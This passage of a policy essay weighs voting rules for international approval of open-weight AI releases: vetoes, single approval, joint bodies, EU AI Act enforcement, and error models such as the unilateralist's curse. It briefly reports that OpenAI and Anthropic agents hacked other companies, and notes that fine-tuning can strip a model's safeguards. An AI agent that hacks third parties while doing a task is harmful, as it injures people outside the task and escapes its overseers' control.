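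The rule would need changes before it could work for open weights. It takes effect only after a refusal, so a developer could avoid it by applying first to the most lenient member. To prevent this, members would have to notify each other before approving a model and wait for objections. They would also have to treat a slightly modified version as the same model, or a developer could fine-tune a refused model and apply elsewhere. An open release also has no particular recipient, and the nuclear guidelines exempt software "in the public domain", meaning software that anyone may pass on without restrictions.

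The record is somewhat discouraging for advocates of a full veto. Even for ingredients of chemical weapons, governments have promised only to consult and have kept the final decision for themselves. One could answer that exports leave more room for correction, because a government that regrets a sale can refuse spare parts or the next shipment, while an open release involves no later deliveries to withhold.

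### When the most fearful member decides

If any member can veto a release, the member that most wants to refuse decides. A state that bears a larger share of the harm than of the benefit could impose its excessive caution on everyone, and a single government that considered all advanced AI intolerable could stop every release.

A member may also refuse out of self-interest. A state where closed models are developed might want to keep free competitors off the market, whatever their risks. Amodei acknowledges that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, though he says this was never his goal. A government with a veto could protect its companies far more thoroughly, because it could prevent publication everywhere. It could also demand concessions on unrelated matters in return for its approval, a known danger of vetoes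 in the Security Council.

Advocates of the veto can limit its misuse by requiring members to base each objection on a list of accepted grounds. The list might include a model's ability to give substantial help with making a pathogen or to break into well-defended computer systems. Lost jobs, lost sales and dislike of the developer's government would not count.

The list should also require that the model add to the existing danger. In 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss and fine-tuned it for malicious tasks to see how dangerous others could make it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company released it after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. They call this standard a moving target, because each release raises the level of danger against which developers judge the next. Members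 could avoid that by comparing every new model with those available on a fixed date, but they would then sometimes block a model when an equally dangerous one was already available.

Experience with nuclear exports suggests that narrow grounds for refusal can keep refusals rare. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says that its members have refused controlled items to only a few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that almost all refusals involved states with nuclear programmes outside international safeguards. But governments also have a commercial reason not to refuse exports lightly, because a refusal loses one of their own companies a sale. That reason is absent when a government vetoes a foreign developer's model, and the veto may even help its own industry.

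Limiting vetoes to listed grounds restricts what a member can object to more than how small a risk it can cite. A very cautious government could cite a tiny chance that a model would help someone start a pandemic. To prevent this, the members would have to agree on tests and thresholds, and reliable ones are still lacking. Requiring reasons also conflicts with the argument that a veto lets members act on secret intelligence. A compromise could let any member delay a release briefly without explanation, but require it to show its evidence to a few officials with security clearance if it wanted a longer delay. These officials would need the power to reject bad reasons. A member they overruled would then have to accept a release it had refused, which the veto was meant to prevent.

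## The case for a joint body that votes

A panel that can overrule a veto is a small joint body. Advocates of a joint vote want such a body to decide every application from the start. Members would sometimes have to accept a release or refusal they disagreed with.

### No member decides alone

If a release needs approval from more than one member but not from all of them, no member can force it through or block it alone. A developer looking for a lenient regulator would have to persuade several members, and so would a government that wanted to keep a free competitor to its own companies off the market. With nine members and a simple majority, each would need five votes.

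Voting also makes harmful releases less likely, because a state that would keep most of the benefit can't approve one without allies. Suppose five of nine members get 90% of the benefit and 50% of the harm, split equally among them. Each of them gains if 0.18B > 0.1H, so the five would approve any release whose harm was less than 1.8 times its benefit, including some that do the group more harm than good. Requiring a larger majority usually lowers this figure, because the winning side bears more of the harm, and if all nine must agree it falls to 1, as it does under a veto. A majority can also selfishly refuse a model that it hardly needs but that the other four members would find very valuable.

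Members also know different things. One may have the best laboratory for biological risks, another may have watched criminals misuse an earlier model, and a third may know how much its universities would gain from a new one. When a single approval or veto decides, a member can act on what it knows without sharing it. In a joint body it has to convince others, so it has a reason to share its evidence. States without a laboratory can use the common report to decide how to vote.

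Secret evidence remains a problem, because a member that relies on it would have to share enough of it with other governments to win their votes. If a few officials with security clearance examined the evidence instead, the delegates would have to trust them, but would at least have chosen them.

A developer would face one set of tests and one threshold. If the joint body refused a model, the developer could not turn to another regulator, because any new application would go back to the same body. Over time, its decisions would become precedents. If it had approved a model that gave a certain amount of help with finding software flaws, the next developer with similar test results could expect approval too.

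### What AI proposals would let a joint body do

Several researchers have designed joint institutions for AI, but most of these institutions would cover training models rather than publishing their weights. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models above a computing-power threshold. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield, describes four institutions: national regulators, an international agency, an agreement on chips, and a project led by the United States with its allies.

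Two other proposals describe votes in more detail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work.

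| Proposal | Who decides | Majority | Power over open-weight releases | If they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | National AI safety institutes | Not specified | Open weights not mentioned in the recommendations; development can be paused | Not specified |
| Trager and colleagues | The organisation's board | Left to its founders | Indirect, through standards for national regulators | Left to its founders |
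| Belfield | National regulators; for the joint project, probably the United States | Probably no vote | National regulators could authorise deployment | The United States probably decides |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China at first | Consensus | Acts earlier, on training | A training run may not start; rules stay as they are |
| Forethought | Member states, by their share of equity | Two thirds | A vote on releasing the project's own weights | The weights stay secret |

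Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which developers may continue unless the institutes find an unacceptable risk, in which case states must pause the model's development. The recommendations do not cover disagreements between the institutes. Suppose the British institute considers a model safe and the Chinese one does not. The treaty contains a veto if one institute can trigger a pause, but it comes close to single-approval recognition if the others must accept the British result. The network becomes a joint body only if its members adopt a voting rule. It would also need to judge some models twice, because a model that is acceptable on a company's own servers may be too dangerous to publish.

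Trager and colleagues would leave decisions about individual models to national regulators. The international organisation they propose would check whether a country had adopted common minimum standards and could enforce them. Other countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. Under this system, one regulator's approval would be enough to release open weights, though the joint body would supervise the regulators. The threat of losing access to chips might keep a regulator careful, but an import ban would do little to stop people downloading a free file. A country would also lose its certificate only after the weights had spread.

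Belfield also expects national regulators to decide on deployment, while an international agency sets standards and monitors compliance. Belfield discusses voting only for the joint project and considers three options: consensus, one vote per state, and votes that partly reflect each state's funding. Each risks gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so Belfield thinks it more likely that the United States would decide after notifying or consulting its partners. The partners could complain or leave, but they could not outvote it.

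The treaty by Scher and colleagues would create a technical body with its own director-general, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, which applies the two-key rule to training instead of publication. Scher and colleagues also concede that it isn't feasible to stop people from using weights that are already public. The treaty would limit further training of older models to 10²³ operations, which might prevent large improvements but not the removal of safeguards, which takes far less computing.

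Only Forethought explicitly proposes a vote on releasing weights. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the eight other founding members 15% between them. Another 10% of the equity would go to countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. A release would need two thirds of the votes. Everyone else together would have at most 48%, so the United States could block any release. To approve one, it would need another 14.7 percentage points, slightly less than the other founders' 15%.

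The main proposal also requires two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this second condition, which could matter because companies may buy non-voting equity. If that equity does not count towards the total and reaches 22%, the American 52% becomes two thirds of the remaining 78%, and the United States could release weights alone. Requiring six founders to agree would prevent this. If possible, the proposal would also enforce that requirement technically, by encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders so that nobody could decrypt them unless six agreed.

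The vote would cover only models that the project owns. Under the draft treaty, members would need permission to train other models using more than 10²⁷ operations. Smaller models could still be dangerous, and states outside the treaty could publish any model they liked. Forethought describes the plan as a work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its details.

### The EU's AI Act

The closest existing example is the European Union's AI Act. *Article 88* gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission assigns this work to its AI Office. National authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers. The 27 member states have therefore let a common institution act for all of them, but their governments do not vote on individual models.

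The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to its *Article 93* page, it can ask a provider to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated copy of the law, includes a definition under which a company can make a model available on the market even if it charges nothing, provided that it acts in the course of a commercial activity. Charging nothing is therefore unlikely to exempt a company from the Act if it gives away weights to attract customers.

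On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The AI Office then began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which adds that lawyers contest the Act's reach. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats the case as the first test of the rules. Formal proceedings could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

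A developer ordered to recall an open-weight model after its release can delete its own copies, stop offering the model as a service and warn the businesses that use it. Like a national ban, a recall might also get large platforms to remove the model, but it would not delete copies on private disks or on servers abroad.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer does not need the Commission's approval before it publishes weights, so the default is release. A fine might make the next developer more careful, but it comes too late for the model in question. To make the release of open weights a joint decision, the EU would have to require approval in advance and say who votes on it.

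### One committee for medicines

The EU already approves many medicines this way. Under its centralised procedure, a company applies once to the European Medicines Agency. The agency's committee for human medicines, which includes a member from every EU country and some additional experts, assesses the application. Two members lead the assessment, and the others comment on their reports. The committee has up to 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. It reaches most of its opinions by consensus, and otherwise decides by an absolute majority of its members. The European Commission then issues one decision for the whole EU.

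The procedure can handle many applications. In 2024 the committee recommended 114 medicines for approval. Its members can publish a dissenting view, but a country whose expert loses the vote cannot withhold the authorisation. Patients and companies therefore get a single answer from people who have seen the same file.

The committee can also change its mind. In July 2024 it recommended refusing lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, because it considered the benefit too small to justify the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. The company asked for a re-examination, and in November the committee recommended the drug for a narrower group of patients, whose genes put them at lower risk. The Commission authorised it in April 2025. Because the decision was shared, the first opinion delayed treatment in every EU country at once, but the company could get a second hearing without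 looking for a friendlier regulator.

A joint body for open weights could copy the two lead assessors and the right to a second hearing, but not the compromise over lecanemab, because nobody can publish weights for a low-risk group only. It could do something similar before publication, such as letting selected researchers use the model through the developer's servers, and vote on the release after they had reported their findings.

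The drug committee's consensus may also be hard to reproduce. Its members are specialists who apply scientific guidelines that regulators have developed over decades, and AI has no equivalent yet. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British AI institute's statement that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. They also describe a dispute over the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide evidence that it is safe. The voting rule partly settles this dispute. If a release needs a majority, an unsure delegate's abstention works like a refusal, so the developer has to supply the proof.

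### When the vote decides nothing

When governments vote instead of specialists, they can deadlock, as EU member states often have over genetically modified crops. The European Food Safety Authority assesses a crop, the Commission proposes a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it. To approve or reject the proposal, they need a qualified majority, now at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the EU's population.

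In February 2014 EU ministers discussed whether farmers could grow a genetically modified maize called 1507. Nineteen of the 28 governments opposed it, five supported it and four abstained, but the opponents had too few weighted votes to reject it under the rules of the time, so the decision fell to the Commission. In 2017 the Commission complained that in 2015 and 2016 it had been obliged to adopt 17 acts on sensitive products, such as modified crops and the weedkiller glyphosate, on which member states could not take a position for or against.

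The deadlock arises because approval and rejection both need a large majority. If a body of nine requires six votes for either, a five-to-four split leaves the matter undecided. The body then needs a default, and in the EU the Commission decides. Governments can abstain or vote against a crop that their voters dislike, and blame the Commission when it approves the crop anyway.

In 2015 the EU eased the conflict by letting member states ban cultivation on their own territory, for reasons such as land use or agricultural policy, even if the crop had EU approval. Seventeen countries opted out for their whole territory that year, and Belgium and the United Kingdom did so for some of their regions. States can enforce these bans because fields don't move. The Commission also proposed a national opt-out for the use of imported genetically modified food and feed, but the European Parliament rejected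 this in October 2015, partly because states would struggle to enforce it in a market without internal border checks. An opt-out for published weights would be even harder to enforce.

A joint body for open weights can avoid the procedural part of this problem by setting a single voting threshold and treating anything short of it as a refusal. It would always reach a result but might still divide along political lines. Governments that agree about a model's abilities may disagree about whether they want to depend on Chinese technology, or how much risk cheap access is worth. The drug committee answers a narrower question, whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for patients. Advocates of a joint body would therefore have a stronger proposal if specialists decided on individual models and governments agreed beforehand on the thresholds for judging them.

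### Powerful states and weighted votes

Even a well-designed joint body can't work unless countries agree to join it. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment of violations. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and would not give up its veto.

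At the end of December, the UN commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Moscow's objections to intrusive inspections and to the temporary American monopoly were also obstacles. Still, states can only give up their vetoes voluntarily, so the most important members must all agree to majority voting before anyone can outvote them.

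One way to attract powerful states is to give them more votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how this worked in Intelsat, the organisation that built a global system of communications satellites. Under the first agreements, in 1964, members' votes depended on their expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed its votes and another 12.5%, so the United States could block them but not make them alone. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

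The United States later accepted less power under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973 and capped its share at 40%. It had expected its lead in satellite technology to shrink, and it had valued control most in the early years, when members had to choose the type of satellite. American negotiators might accept a similar bargain on AI if they expected their lead to shrink, but Forethought notes that they would be less willing if they expected it to grow.

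Intelsat had one dominant member. A body for open weights would need at least two, which makes weighted votes much less useful. If a release requires two thirds of the votes, a member can block it alone only with more than one third. If the United States and China both insist on that share, they will together hold more than two thirds. They can then approve any release together, and either can block one alone. The other members' votes never change the result, so the body works the same way as the two-key rule.

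Drafters could give the other members some influence by also requiring a majority of states, as Forethought does with its founders. The United States and China could still block a release, but they could no longer impose one on everyone else. Trager and colleagues suggest a weaker privilege, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board reserves ten seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. A reserved seat guarantees a hearing and a vote, but not a veto. It would preserve the advantages of a joint body better than weighted votes, if the United States and China accepted it.

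### Capture and delay

Companies could concentrate their lobbying on a single institution, and a captured joint body would do more damage than one captured regulator among many. But a company would have to win over a majority of the body's members, and the body could publish their votes and reasons. Trager and colleagues point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from responsibly managed forests. Its assembly has environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so that industry cannot dominate it. An AI body could similarly balance developers, safety researchers and users of open models on an advisory council, while leaving the votes to the regulators.

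States could also misuse the body to learn their rivals' secrets, a danger that Trager and colleagues take seriously. A developer that plans to publish its weights has less to hide, but if the body refuses the model, protecting those weights from theft becomes especially important. Inspectors could work at the developer's site. The treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices from a training facility, and drafters could adopt the same rule for tests before release.

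Delay is harder to avoid, both in creating a joint body and in running it. According to Belfield, the International Atomic Energy Agency needed thirteen years after its founding to agree on a model for inspections. Intelsat's members signed their first agreements in 1964, two years after the American law that started the process. They moved much faster because the United States negotiated with a small group of allies and postponed the most difficult questions. That approach would suit an agreement among friendly states better than one that includes China.

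Once the body exists, a 210-day assessment like the one for medicines might take up much of an AI model's useful life. Shorter deadlines would help, but with refusal as the default, members that wanted to stop a release could let the deadline pass. To overcome obstruction, Intelsat lowered the votes needed in addition to the American ones from 12.5% to 8.5% if members could not agree within 60 days on certain decisions, such as budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

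A falling threshold is risky for open weights, because a release that failed for good reasons in January might pass in March without any new evidence. Drafters could instead let a few members briefly delay an approved release and require more votes to extend the delay. In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the director-general can change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve them. In a joint body of nine, three members might similarly postpone an approved release for 30 days to run another test, but they would have to persuade two more members to postpone it any longer.

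## Which mistakes each rule makes, and what they cost

A stricter rule leads to fewer false approvals but more false refusals. To choose between the rules, members need to know how many mistakes of each kind to expect and how much harm each would do. Economists and philosophers have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly as it applies to companies, juries and scientists.

### Counting the mistakes

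Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, considered an organisation whose n members each approve or reject a project. A member approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with probability p₂, where p₁ is larger because members have some ability to tell the two apart. The project goes ahead if at least k members approve. If each member approves with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

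h(k, n, p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where j runs from k to n and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n.

Suppose five members consider an open-weight release and each judges it correctly 80% of the time, so that p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.2. Under single-approval recognition, a developer that may apply to all five gets a bad release through 67.2% of the time, because all five refuse it with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 32.8%. A good release passes 99.97% of the time, because all five wrongly refuse it with probability of only 0.2⁵. Under a member veto, 32.8% of good releases pass and 0.03% of bad ones. If three of the five must approve, a bad release passes with probability 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%, and a good one with probability 94.2%.

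The best rule depends on the costs. Let α be the share of proposed releases that are good, G the average gain from a good release and L the average loss from a bad one. Sah and Stiglitz combine them into one number,

β = (1 − α)L / αG,

which is the expected loss from bad proposals divided by the expected gain from good ones. If β = 1, releasing everything without any tests would on average do neither good nor harm. The expected value of a rule is proportional to h₁ − βh₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the shares of good and bad releases that pass.

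Raising the requirement from k to k + 1 approvals stops only the releases that get exactly k. With five members, a good release gets exactly k approvals with probability C(5, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁵⁻ᵏ, and a bad one with probability C(5, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁵⁻ᵏ. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 4²ᵏ⁻⁵, because each approval multiplies the odds that the release is good by four and each refusal divides them by four. The stricter rule is better when β exceeds this ratio, which is 4⁻³ = 1/64 for k = 1 and 4³ = 64 for k = 4.

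| Approvals needed out of five | Good releases that pass | Bad releases that pass | Best rule when β is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 67.2% | 1/1,024 and 1/64 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 26.3% | 1/64 and 1/4 |
| 3 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 1/4 and 4 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.7% | 4 and 64 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.03% | 64 and 1,024 |

Below 1/1,024 the members should approve everything without looking, and above 1,024 they should refuse even a model that all five consider good.

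If 90% of proposals are good, β = L/9G. Unanimity is then best only if the loss from a bad release is more than 9 × 64 = 576 times the gain from a good one, and a single approval is best only if the loss is less than about a seventh of the gain. A simple majority is best when the loss is between 2.25 and 36 times the gain. If the drafters considered only these three rules, they would switch from a simple majority to unanimity when the loss reached about 96 times the gain, but requiring four approvals out of five would serve them better at that point than either.

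A loss of 576 times the gain is conceivable. If one bad release in a hundred led to a pandemic that did 100,000 times as much harm as a good release does good, L would be at least 1,000 times G, and unanimity would be the best rule. For models whose worst effect is more fraud, unanimity would probably be far too strict.

Nobody has measured β for open-weight releases, and it's likely to change as models improve. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's August 2025 tests of gpt-oss, in which the larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A rule that suited the open models of 2024 may be too lenient for later ones.

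The best rule also depends on how accurate the members' tests are. If each member is right only 60% of the time, an approval multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of four. Unanimity is then best once β exceeds 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, and above 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 the members should release nothing. At 90% accuracy, unanimity is best only when β exceeds 9³ = 729. Sah and Stiglitz show that when members are equally prone to both mistakes, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as they become more accurate or more numerous. Since reliable tests of dangerous abilities are scarce, these results are a reason to start with a strict rule and relax it as the tests improve.

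Sah and Stiglitz also count the tests each rule requires. A joint body of five members who all test every model runs five tests per model. Under single-approval recognition, testing ends with the first approval, on average after 1.25 tests of a good model and 3.4 of a bad one. If members with vetoes test one after another and stop at the first refusal, a good model takes 3.4 tests on average and a bad one 1.25. Testing in sequence saves money but takes longer, and it delays good models most under a veto.

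### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several people can act alone, too many harmful actions will go ahead, even if nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

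In their model, each of N agents estimates the value of an action as its true value V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, a harmful action goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. Suppose V = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time, but at least one of five does so about 58% of the time, because the outcome depends on the highest of the five estimates, which tends to be too high. Single-approval recognition has the same weakness, because the member with the most favourable estimate decides. If three of the five had to agree, they would act wrongly only about 3% of the time.

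Giving each member a veto replaces the curse with the opposite problem. If every agent has to agree, the outcome depends on the lowest estimate, so a single pessimist can block a good action. With V = +1 and the same errors, at least one of five agents will veto a beneficial release 58% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the agents share their evidence before deciding, or hold a majority vote, which in effect follows the middle estimate and ignores the extremes. If they cannot communicate, each can require a margin of safety. When the true values of possible actions also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. Under single-approval recognition, members could similarly raise the standard for approval as more states join.

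People do not seem to make this adjustment well on their own. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers and AI researchers. Participants often imposed an event on everyone when it looked only slightly better to them than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which made them more careful. This caution was usually too weak to offset their readiness to act, but it reduced mistakes when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Regulators considering an advanced AI model fit that description fairly well, so they may be less reckless than the simple model predicts.

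Critics object that acting alone has often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands against the opinion of his profession, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm. It argues that tribal loyalty, punishment of dissent and the difficulty of finding better methods already discourage such people enough. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have done harm in the past. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They add that successes may be easier to remember than failures.

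The examples of Tubman and Petrov only weakly support a single-approval rule. Tubman did not share her opponents' goals, whereas the unilateralist's curse concerns people who want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. Petrov prevented something rather than starting it, so his example supports a veto at least as well.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives a better reason not to worry about every case. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials can catch the dangers. In Armstrong's view, the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated fields and small risks of enormous harm. Advanced open-weight models can involve all three, and no later trial can catch a mistake once the weights are public. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* also considers unilateral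 action beneficial when its possible harms are minor and easy to reverse. This would favour single approval for a small translation model, for instance, because even though nobody could recall it, there would be little harm to reverse.

### When developers try again

A developer normally needs to apply to several members to get the full benefit of single-approval recognition. In Sah and Stiglitz (1984), *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a project that one firm rejects goes to another, which may accept it. If the agreement allowed only one application, one member would decide, and in the five-member example 80% of good releases and 20% of bad ones would pass. With two applications, 96% of good releases and 36% of bad ones would pass.

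Members could therefore prevent many false approvals by banning second applications, but they would also have to stop developers from applying first to the member most likely to say yes, perhaps by assigning each application by lot. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar rule, under which the tallest person in the group decides. They note that it removes the group's bias but leaves everyone exposed to that person's errors. A simple majority would still do better on both measures, with 94.2% and 5.8%.

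Repeat applications are much less dangerous under a veto. Suppose a developer submits the same model ten times and all five members judge it afresh each time. Under a veto, a good release has a 1 − 0.672¹⁰ ≈ 98% chance of eventually passing, and a bad one has a chance of about 0.3%. Under a simple majority, a bad release would pass within ten attempts about 45% of the time. Real reassessments would not be independent, because members would remember and often repeat their earlier conclusions. Still, a veto looks considerably better if members commit to re-examining refused models with new tests. A joint body needs to limit resubmissions without new evidence.

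The rule also affects what developers submit. Sah and Stiglitz expect inventors to concentrate on projects that are likely to be accepted. If almost everything passes, developers have less reason to spend money on removing dangerous knowledge before they apply. This would reduce the share of good proposals and raise β, making a lenient rule look worse than it does in the table.

### Members that lean one way or err together

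In the table, members are equally prone to both mistakes. But regulators may be too cautious because they fear blame. Suppose each member approves only half of the good releases and 5% of the bad ones. At least one of five such members approves a good release 96.9% of the time and a bad one 22.6% of the time. A simple majority would approve only half of the good releases. Single approval is then the best rule for any β between about 0.04 and 0.77, so if 90% of proposals are good, it is best even when the harm from a bad release is six times the benefit of a good one.

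Careless regulators, by contrast, strengthen the case for requiring unanimity, which gives each regulator a veto. If each approves 95% of good releases and half of the bad ones, unanimity is best once β exceeds about 1.3, or when the harm from a bad release is about 12 times the benefit of a good one. Governments that disagree about single approval and vetoes may therefore be disagreeing about whether regulators are usually timid or lax.

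The assumption that members err independently matters even more, and it may be false if regulators use similar tests and advisers. Suppose all five share one judgement half the time, and that judgement is right 80% of the time. The other half of the time, they judge independently as before. Single approval then passes 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 67.2% = 43.6% of bad releases, and unanimity passes 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.03% = 10.0%.

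| Rule | Good releases that pass (independent → often shared) | Bad releases that pass (independent → often shared) |
|---|---|---|
| One approval | 99.97% → 90.0% | 67.2% → 43.6% |
| Three of five | 94.2% → 87.1% | 5.8% → 12.9% |
| Unanimity | 32.8% → 56.4% | 0.03% → 10.0% |

Shared errors make the rules more alike and undermine the main advantage of a veto. Five approvals multiply the odds that a release is good by 1,024 when members judge independently, but by only 56.4/10.0 ≈ 5.6 when they often share errors. In this example with shared errors, neither unanimity nor single approval is ever the best choice. Unanimity still beats four out of five only when β exceeds 64, but by then releasing nothing is better than either. Single approval beats two out of five only when β is so low that approving everything is better still.

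If all five members relied entirely on one report, every rule would pass 80% of good releases and 20% of bad ones, however many votes it required. A joint body that votes on a common assessment is closer to this case than you would expect from its size.

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI regulators err together, but there is evidence about AI models that judge other models' answers, and regulators may use such judges in their tests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges built on GPT, Claude and Grok. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When the average correlation is ρ, n judges carry about as much statistical information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so these three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The five regulators in the example have ρ = 0.5, which makes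 them equivalent to about 1.7.

Better judges may still make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

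Variety among judges can make a group's vote more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight judges to six leading ones, the group's effective size rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But variety does not replace competence, since the GPT, Claude and Grok judges reached 93.3% on their own. This suggests dividing the work among regulators. One could test whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, while another fine-tunes it to remove its safeguards.

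### Voting against one's own evidence

So far every member has voted as its own test suggests, but a member that considers how the others will vote may not. Suppose five members have vetoes, β = 1, and one member's test suggests that a model is dangerous. Its refusal changes the result only if the other four approve. If they follow their own tests, four tests then favour the model and one does not, so the model is 64 times as likely to be good as bad. The member should apparently ignore its own test and approve.

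The others can reason in the same way, and their approvals are then weaker evidence about the model. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that when jurors reason this way, requiring a unanimous vote to convict can produce many mistakes of both kinds, and a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

In the five-member example, let x be the probability that a member approves despite an unfavourable test. Each member then approves a good release with probability a = 0.8 + 0.2x and a bad one with probability b = 0.2 + 0.8x. A member with an unfavourable test has no reason to prefer either vote when (0.2/0.8) × (a/b)⁴ = 1, which gives x ≈ 0.56. The veto then lets through 11% of bad releases and blocks 37% of good ones. With strategic voting, it therefore makes both mistakes more often than a simple majority, which makes each 5.8% of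 the time.

However, this happens because β = 1 is far too low to justify a veto. If β is between 64 and 1,024, odds of 64 to 1 are not good enough for approval, and a member with an unfavourable test should refuse. Unanimity is the best rule in exactly this range. For the most dangerous class of models, then, members with vetoes would have no reason to vote against their own evidence. Sah and Stiglitz did not encounter the problem because they let members follow their evidence or vote against it, but not ignore it.

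*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies the same reasoning to single approval. An approval matters only if nobody else approves, which suggests that the others have seen something bad. If 15 people are each right 75% of the time and good and bad outcomes matter equally, someone with a favourable impression should act only about 15% of the time. In the five-member example with β = 1, this kind of caution would cut the share of bad releases that pass from 67% to 37%, but it would also stop 11% of good ones. A majority vote would again pass fewer bad releases and stop fewer good ones.

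In practice, a developer would probably apply to one regulator after another, so the later ones could be told what the earlier ones decided. If four have refused and the fifth gets a favourable test, the odds that the release is good are 1/64 of what they were before any test. An agreement under which one approval is enough should therefore require developers to disclose every earlier refusal, and regulators to take those refusals into account.

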